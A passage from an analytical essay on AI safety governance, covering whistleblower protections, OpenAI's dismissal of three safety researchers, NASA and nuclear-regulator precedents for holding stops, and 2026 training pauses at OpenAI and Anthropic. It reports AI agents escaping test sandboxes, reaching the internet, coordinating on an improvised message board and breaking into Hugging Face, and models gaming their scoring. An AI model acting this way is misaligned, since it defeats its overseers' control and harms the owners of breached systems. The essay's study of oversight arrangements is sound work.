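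California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's other rules. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

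If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas in the Challenger teleconference it fell on the engineers who opposed the launch.

The main restriction in California's AI law is on who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and excludes contractors. An engineer who keeps the training cluster running might notice a problem but not be protected for reporting it.

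SB 53 also gives legal force to a company's own stop rules. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so ignoring a published stop trigger breaks the law. Another California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers to punish employees for refusing to take part in illegal activity. Together, these laws seem to let an engineer refuse to continue a training run that the company's framework says must stop. This would be close to a real right to hold a stop, but a company can weaken it by writing vague triggers, or by amending the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

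### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. People who report need only reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They may report internally or go straight to the authorities, and may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. If they suffer a penalty afterwards, the employer has to justify it.

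The directive protects reports of breaches. Ignoring a serious danger may count as a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive would generally not protect researchers employed in San Francisco. Britain's whistleblower law also covers reports that anyone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, and it overrides confidentiality agreements that would prevent such reports.

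The United States still had no federal equivalent in early December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The last category would include many dangers that no rule yet forbids.

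The bill also protects more people than SB 53. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it covers former employees and contractors, who would not have to prove a violation as long as they acted in good faith. The House version, reproduced on congress.wiki, forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for informing a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. The Senate version also protects reports to one's own boss, and its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*.

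The bill has support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first. Democrats will then control both houses, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it remains unclear what form their work on AI will take.

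A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers at large AI developers a right to sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A federal AI law could also override state rules, though Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company's draft bill would leave whistleblower protection to the states (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

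### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all been outspoken about safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined the incident with Redwood Research. Wang had promoted the idea of "pacing" AI development that inspired the staff statement in July.

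Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. On 1 September a news site claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Looking for the source of the story, OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, had passed on the information, and found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

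The researchers believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak and Balesni had been arguing inside the company against designs that would stop people from reading a model's reasoning. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said a manager told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt, but said OpenAI had authorised the conversation and he had removed company secrets first. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press.

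Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, but did not explain what was.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company said each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that using Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

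The public evidence does not settle the matter. The timing, the lack of written reasons and the choice of three prominent critics fit the researchers' account. But OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking what someone shared. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi largely sides with the researchers but accepts that a company with good reasons might be unable to publish them. OpenAI could tell an independent reviewer what happened to the other employees it called in. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the stated reason would look much weaker.

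Outsiders face the same difficulty with other dismissals at OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In April 2024, it had dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

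Whether SB 53 would help Balesni or Korbak is doubtful. They worked on safety, so they probably count as covered employees, and their warnings to OpenAI's executives could qualify if they concerned a catastrophic risk. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom an employee can safely report. Companies increasingly promise to give such evaluators access, but employees have the least legal protection when they talk to them.

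Whatever OpenAI's motives, the dismissals seem to have frightened people. In an open letter on 8 October, the three wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep letting its researchers talk to those outside the company. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The three had feared that it would break off its relationships with METR and Redwood, but it later announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from both. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

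Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the case on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and whether it would promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They gave the company until 13 November to reply.

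The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees had raised the problem internally, as most whistleblowers prefer to do, but the executives put the release deadline first and answered that testing had to move fast. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, though not over the dismissals, blaming a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same challenge.

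The three researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Anthropic has partly done this in its agreement with METR, which gives METR's people access much like an employee's. Under the agreement, staff should share information with them except in listed categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models. Under such a rule, a researcher knows before a conversation what she must withhold, and a company that dismisses her has to say which category she disclosed.

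## Who may overrule a stop and who may restart

Protecting people who call a stop achieves little if someone else can lift it soon after. An organisation can decide beforehand who may overrule a stop, what evidence a restart needs and who may see the reasons. NASA and the US nuclear regulator learned from failed stops how much these arrangements matter. AI companies began writing their own in 2023 and had to use them in 2026.

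### What an organisation has to settle

It usually makes sense to let many people call a stop but only a few lift it. Suppose any operator can halt a production line, but the production manager and the safety manager must both agree to restart it. An over-cautious operator can lose the company an hour of production, but a dangerous line restarts only if both managers wrongly judge it safe. This safeguard is weaker if the safety manager reports to the production manager, or if both lose a bonus when output falls. Colleagues will also find it harder to trust the judgement of someone who is responsible for the schedule, even if that person judges the evidence honestly.

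The evidence for a safety stop is seldom conclusive, so the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. For example, a company may accept a 1% chance of failure and have tests that put the chance somewhere between 0.2% and 5%. Those results would keep the stop in place if supporters of the work had to show that it was safe, but would let the work resume if objectors had to show that it was dangerous.

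Restart criteria are most useful if they address the cause of the problem and people write them before the pressure starts. Replacing a blown fuse gets a machine running again but doesn't show why the fuse blew. It also helps if someone other than the repairer checks the repair.

A company can also require anyone who overrules a stop to sign a record of the decision, with the objections attached, and show it to outsiders. People are likely to be more careful with a decision they will have to defend. But a full account of a security weakness could help attackers, and managers who fear embarrassment may write less down.

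### NASA's technical authority

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers tried three times to have the military photograph the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members.

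In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had been expected to prove the situation unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been before the Challenger launch. The Columbia engineers could hardly do so without the pictures they were asking for.

The Board also objected that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements and the waivers from them, while its managers answered for cost and schedule. It recommended a separate technical authority that would control the requirements, grant all waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

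NASA first gave this authority to senior engineers appointed by its chief engineer, each responsible for the standards in one system or field. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it moved the authority to its field centres. Engineering and safety officers there work alongside each programme but are funded separately. If they disagree with the programme's manager, they can escalate the dispute as far as the administrator. The centres depend on the programmes for much of their work, so the officers are less independent of the programmes than the Board had proposed.

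In June 2006, NASA administrator Michael Griffin overruled the agency's two most senior technical officials. At the readiness review for the shuttle Discovery, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor opposed launching until engineers had redesigned some foam ramps on the fuel tank. Griffin argued that the launch risked only the vehicle, because the crew could wait for rescue at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. He also worried that a delay would leave less time between later flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew could get home safely and did not appeal. They put their objections on record, and NASA disclosed the disagreement to the press. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

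The technical authority could not hold a stop against the administrator, Griffin, who was responsible for both the schedule and safety. But Griffin had to overrule named officials and give reasons that outsiders could examine, whereas Challenger's launch director never heard that anyone had objected. NASA did hold a stop in February 2009. A valve had cracked on an earlier flight, and after a review of almost 14 hours, managers agreed that they did not yet understand the risk. They delayed Discovery for more tests, and it launched on 15 March.

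NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but that record is weak evidence that the reform worked. The agency had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 flights safely even without the reform.

### The shutdown order at Davis-Besse

An outside regulator has no launch schedule to meet, but it may still give too much weight to the regulated company's costs. In 2001 inspectors at a South Carolina nuclear plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that control rods pass through in the reactor's lid. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the pressure could blow the nozzle out and let coolant escape. That August the regulator, the NRC, asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

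FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down to refuel the following spring. In November NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year. FirstEnergy offered instead to shut the plant down on 16 February and to take some precautions in the meantime, such as running the reactor slightly cooler. The NRC accepted and never issued the order.

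In March 2002 workers repairing a nozzle found a hole that leaking acid had eaten in the reactor's lid. It was about the size of an American football and went through more than six inches of steel. The lining that still held back the coolant, at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, was about three-eighths of an inch thick and had begun to bulge. When the NRC agreed to wait, it had been worried about cracked nozzles and did not know about the hole. An inspection in December would have given workers a chance to find it about seven weeks earlier.

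The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency could act if it lacked reasonable assurance that the public was safe, but the inspector general found that it seemed to have required absolute proof of a safety problem. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected these criticisms and defended the decision as a sound judgement about safety.

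In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant. Staff used guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence, did not always follow it, and recorded little of their reasoning. They underestimated the risk, but even their estimate was above the level the commission generally accepted. A regulator with the legal power to stop a plant can therefore fail to use it if nobody has written down what evidence justifies a shutdown.

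FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about the company's earlier inspections. In 2006 it admitted that its employees had knowingly made false statements, and it paid $28 million under an agreement to avoid prosecution. An outside body that controls a stop needs its own access to the evidence, because otherwise the company that wants to restart may decide what that body sees.

The NRC was much firmer about the restart. By then everyone could see the damage, and FirstEnergy had to show that the plant was safe. A special panel drew up a checklist that covered management's attitude to safety as well as the new reactor lid, and held public meetings about progress. The plant stayed shut until March 2004, and the NRC then required annual outside assessments for five years.

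### Anthropic's promise to pause

No regulator has similar control over frontier AI training in the United States, so companies mostly write their own stop rules. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, had an unusually clear one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. From 2024 it also had to make the case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue.

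Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to delaying development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
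- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it has matched their overall level of safety.

Under either commitment, uncertainty about competitors favours carrying on. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply. The first delay can also end because a rival has caught up, even if the model is no safer.

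Anthropic explained the change by saying that tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that it was high either. It added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might find it impossible to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

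Critics thought the company had removed the part of the policy most likely to restrain it. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told TIME that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that would raise the alarm. NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring damage in much the same way. The change also weakens employees' case for a pause, since they can no longer simply say that the safeguards are missing and the policy therefore requires one.

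*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by an Anthropic insider, argues that the old promise was never as binding as it looked. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. That is true, and a company gains little from a promise it expects to break. But a rule still restrains managers somewhat if they must publicly rewrite it before they can ignore it. Anthropic could have kept the old trigger and required its board to publish reasons each time it decided not to pause.

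Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board. The board and Trust must approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other companies already create. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, so the policy lacks the separation between safety and schedule that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted.

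Later amendments strengthened the Trust. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), since April the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers have needed its approval. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the board and Trust may consider the report before they do.

### OpenAI's restarts

OpenAI made an important restart decision before it announced any pause. By early July 2026, agents in its cybersecurity tests had found ways to reach the internet through a server that stored software packages, and had shared the methods on a message board they improvised. Their activity caused an outage on the server by 4 July. According to OpenAI, its security team blocked one known route, removed exposed passwords and other credentials, and rebuilt the server. The tests then resumed. About a week later, agents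 in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face.

The engineers had dealt with the broken server and one way out that they knew about. They had not found out why agents kept looking for ways out, or whether others remained. In effect, their condition for restarting was that the system worked again.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. On 7 August, when it announced its concern about Astra's cyberattack skills, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models meant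 for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI said in the August announcement that, before restarting that run, it planned to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model would do as intended. It did not publish a score the model had to reach or name the person who would decide whether to restart.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. As evidence that Astra was ready for release, the company described a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which an older model tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and neither of its two accounts of the August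 pause mentions an outside check on the decision to resume.

OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for one kind of stop, so staff do not have to prove that a model is dangerous. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. Staff still have to carry out the pause.

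On 28 September, during its next training pause, OpenAI proposed a similar principle for whole training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration.

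OpenAI restarted training three days later, on 1 October, but did not announce it until 23 October. Business Standard reports that the agents OpenAI had set to attack its defences found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside, and that each weakness allowed some limited internet access. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. But METR and Redwood Research had not verified its fixes for the separate weaknesses they had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

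OpenAI has not said what safeguards would justify lifting its ban on internet access during training (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). If it lifts the ban without stating a test, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether evidence or commercial pressure led to the decision.

OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October launch because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. OpenAI still listed the model as held back on 18 November. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may examine these decisions.

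### Anthropic's narrower stops

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had already stopped some of its work.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during outside partners' tests. The company halted outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. Before resuming, it installed a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and moved high-risk tests to better-isolated systems. It also required outside testers to check that their test environments were sealed and to watch each run live.

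Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending a better version of the monitor. These conditions were more specific than OpenAI's, but Anthropic likewise decided for itself whether it had met them.

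*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical commentary, judges this training pause smaller than OpenAI's. That may be right, but Anthropic had also acted earlier in the year, before the break-ins. In February it discarded three days of training on a model that was learning to game its scoring system. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because they were arriving faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after their faults were fixed and they had passed a new review.

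Some faulty environments stayed in training because reviewers had wrongly dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms. Each dismissal in effect overruled a stop, and Anthropic has since been tightening the grounds for dismissing a warning. A company could also record every dismissal, have a second person check a random sample, and track how often the reviewers were wrong.

Anthropic planned an independent review, with METR, of the break-ins. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed that its models could misbehave so severely. This is a reason to be cautious about any restart based mainly on a developer's own tests.

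The table compares the main stops of the summer and autumn. In each case the company itself made or will make the restart decision.

| Stop | Stated condition for restarting | Who checked | Latest known position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, announced in August | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of good behaviour | OpenAI | Large run restarted on 28 August |
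| OpenAI's September training pause | Defences tested and weaknesses repaired | OpenAI | Resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | New monitoring, better isolation and rules for partners | Anthropic, with a METR review of the incidents planned | Resumed by 31 August |
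| Anthropic's riskier training environments | New monitoring, and human review for some | Anthropic | Mostly resumed by 31 August |

### What the stops cost

These stops show that AI companies can halt valuable work even when no law or regulator has ordered them to. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research but published no total. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which is a separate expense from the pause. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay could have cost them more than computing time.

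OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's halted tests all came after the companies' own models had reached outside systems they were not supposed to reach, and most of the work resumed within weeks. Anthropic's April freeze and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence that a company will stop because of a warning sign alone. But managers at both companies chose these stops, so none of them shows what would happen if an evaluator or a board demanded a stop that the chief executive opposed.

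A short stop can be adequate. If engineers can repair a fault in 11 days, keeping the work halted for longer only adds expense. But outsiders can find it hard to tell a real repair from a hurried restart when the company judges its own repair and announces the restart three weeks later.

### Evaluators and boards as holders of a stop

METR's employee-like access to Anthropic began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators own no shares in the company they assess. METR will publish its conclusions, which Anthropic cannot forbid, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

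That access should make it harder for a company to mislead its evaluators as FirstEnergy misled the NRC. But the METR team has only six people, and in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, and Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of them. Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic's executives still decide whether to continue.

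OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In a CNBC report, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for this work. An evaluator that depends on the company for fees or continued access has a reason to soften its findings.

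Board committees, by contrast, can have real authority over a chief executive but usually know much less about the work. Under commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, its board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. That is close to the power the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted for NASA's technical authority. There is no public account of the committee using this power against management's wishes, and its members rely largely on what managers tell them. The revolt that restored Altman in 2023 also showed that a board's legal power may not last if staff and investors side with the chief executive.

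A company could combine the two. Its contract with an evaluator could let the evaluator halt a named training run or release for a few days after a serious finding. Only the board committee could lift the halt, and management would have to show the committee that it had met restart conditions agreed before the run began. If the committee overruled the evaluator, it would record its reasons and publish them within a month, except for details that would help an attacker.

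The arrangement would sometimes halt harmless work. To limit the expense, the committee could promise to meet within two days, and the evaluator could publish how many of its halts were unnecessary. The company should not be able to cancel the contract during a halt, and the evaluator's funding should not depend on how often it orders a halt.

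## Courts, governments and the organisation that refuses them

A board can hold a stop against a chief executive, but a court or a government can also pressure the board. It is also harder to say who is right, because a manager who wants work to resume usually speaks for the owners, whereas judges apply the law and many governments answer to voters. An organisation that refuses them may be protecting the public or overruling people the public elected.

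### What outsiders can do that managers cannot

A manager can dismiss someone who disobeys, but a court can fine or imprison them, whether they are junior staff or the chief executive. It can also forbid people to discuss its orders. Some agencies have similar powers. The FBI can send a company a national security letter, which demands certain customer records and usually bars the company from revealing that it received the letter. The company may consult a lawyer but can't look for allies, and outsiders can't judge whether the demand is reasonable.

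Governments can threaten people who had no say in the decision, such as a local employee or a customer who depends on public contracts. If several firms sell similar products, officials can tell each one that its rivals have already agreed. A firm may be unable to check this because negotiations are mostly confidential, and competition law restricts what it can arrange with those rivals.

### Orders, disputed orders and threats

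How an organisation should respond depends on whether it faces a lawful order, an order it can still contest, or only a threat to take business elsewhere. Suppose an AI company has withheld a model because it could help people attack power stations, and a government agency wants to use the model.

If a court with authority over the company orders it to hand over the model, and the company loses its final appeal, it has to obey or accept the penalty. It can still ask for conditions, such as keeping the model in a secure building and limiting who may use it. Individual employees can resign rather than do the work. But a company that chose which final judgments to obey would itself be dangerous, especially if it controlled powerful technology.

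A company that can still contest an order can ask a court to suspend it until an appeal is over. It should not ignore the order, even if it is sure it will win. In 1963 Martin Luther King and other campaigners marched in Birmingham, Alabama, despite a court order forbidding it. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld their convictions for contempt because they had disobeyed the order without first asking a court to lift it.

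If a government agency only threatens to buy from someone else, the company normally has no duty to sell. It can refuse and bear the loss, so it mostly needs savings and other customers. The law also limits the pressure officials can apply. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into cutting ties with a group in order to punish its views.

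Officials may blur these differences by hinting at powers they have not used. A company can ask them to put the demand in writing and name the law behind it. Staff then know whether the demand is an order, and lawyers have something to challenge.

### Apple, Lavabit and a Russian voting app

Apple faced a court order it could contest. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. Too many wrong passcodes might have erased its data, so on 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI keep guessing without that risk. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work.

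Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, objected in a public letter, and the company asked the court to cancel the order. Apple argued that no law let the government make its engineers build a tool that could endanger every iPhone user. The FBI replied that it had a warrant, that the phone's owner (the attacker's employer) had agreed to the search, and that its request concerned one phone. In March the New York Times reported that some Apple engineers might refuse to write the software or might resign. Apple had estimated that the job would need six to ten people, so a few refusals could have mattered.

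The engineers never had to choose, because the government dropped the case. The day before the hearing, it asked for a delay, saying an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it said it had the data and withdrew, so no appeals court ruled on the order. Contesting the order had given Apple a few weeks, and in that time the FBI found another way into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that poor communication within the FBI had slowed that search.

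Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, had far fewer resources. In summer 2013 the FBI wanted data about one of its customers. Court records later identified him as Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked secret documents on US surveillance. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, did not supply the data, the FBI obtained a warrant for the encryption keys that protected all his customers. He offered to collect the one customer's data himself, but prosecutors refused. The court also barred him from telling anyone about the demand for the keys.

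Levison handed over the keys as 11 pages of tiny print, which the FBI said it could not read. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them in electronic form. He did so after two days, and closed Lavabit on 8 August. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, largely because he had not raised his main arguments in the lower court, where he had at first represented himself. Closing Lavabit stopped the FBI from using the keys on new messages, but his customers lost their email service.

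In Russia, the state put pressure on companies' employees. Before the parliamentary election of September 2021, allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny published an app that showed voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The authorities had outlawed Navalny's organisation as extremist and demanded that Apple and Google remove the app. Both did so on 17 September, the first day of voting. News organisations reported that officials had threatened to prosecute named local employees. The Washington Post later reported that agents had gone to the Moscow home of a senior Google executive and given her 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel, but agents found her there, and the company removed the app within hours.

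### Who is within reach

Apple could afford to fight the FBI in court for years, but its wealth did not help it in Moscow. In these cases and others, the outcome depended largely on whom the authorities could punish and what that person could do. The FBI needed several Apple engineers to write software that did not yet exist. In the Moscow case, the executives who controlled the app stores were safe in California, but they had to decide whether to risk a colleague going to jail. At Lavabit, one man owned the company and held the keys, so a judge only had to put pressure on him. The number of people refusing also matters. Any state can find one local manager to threaten, but Quisling's government could not lock up most of Norway's teachers.

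Before a dispute begins, an organisation can list everyone who could do what a government might demand, and everyone the government could punish for a refusal. It can split passwords or keys so that no single person can hand them over, and hold some of them in another country. This may not protect local staff, because the Russian agents threatened people who probably could not remove the app themselves. Russia had also passed a law that summer requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices, which would give the authorities more people to threaten. An organisation therefore has to decide whether to keep staff in such a country, and if it means to refuse, it should move them and their families out first.

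These precautions can also block legitimate orders. If no one at an AI company can be made to hand over a dangerous model, a court investigating an accident may be unable to examine it. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand how inspectors can study a model without taking a copy.

### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the US government used several kinds of pressure at once against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to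 $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out the two disputed uses.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

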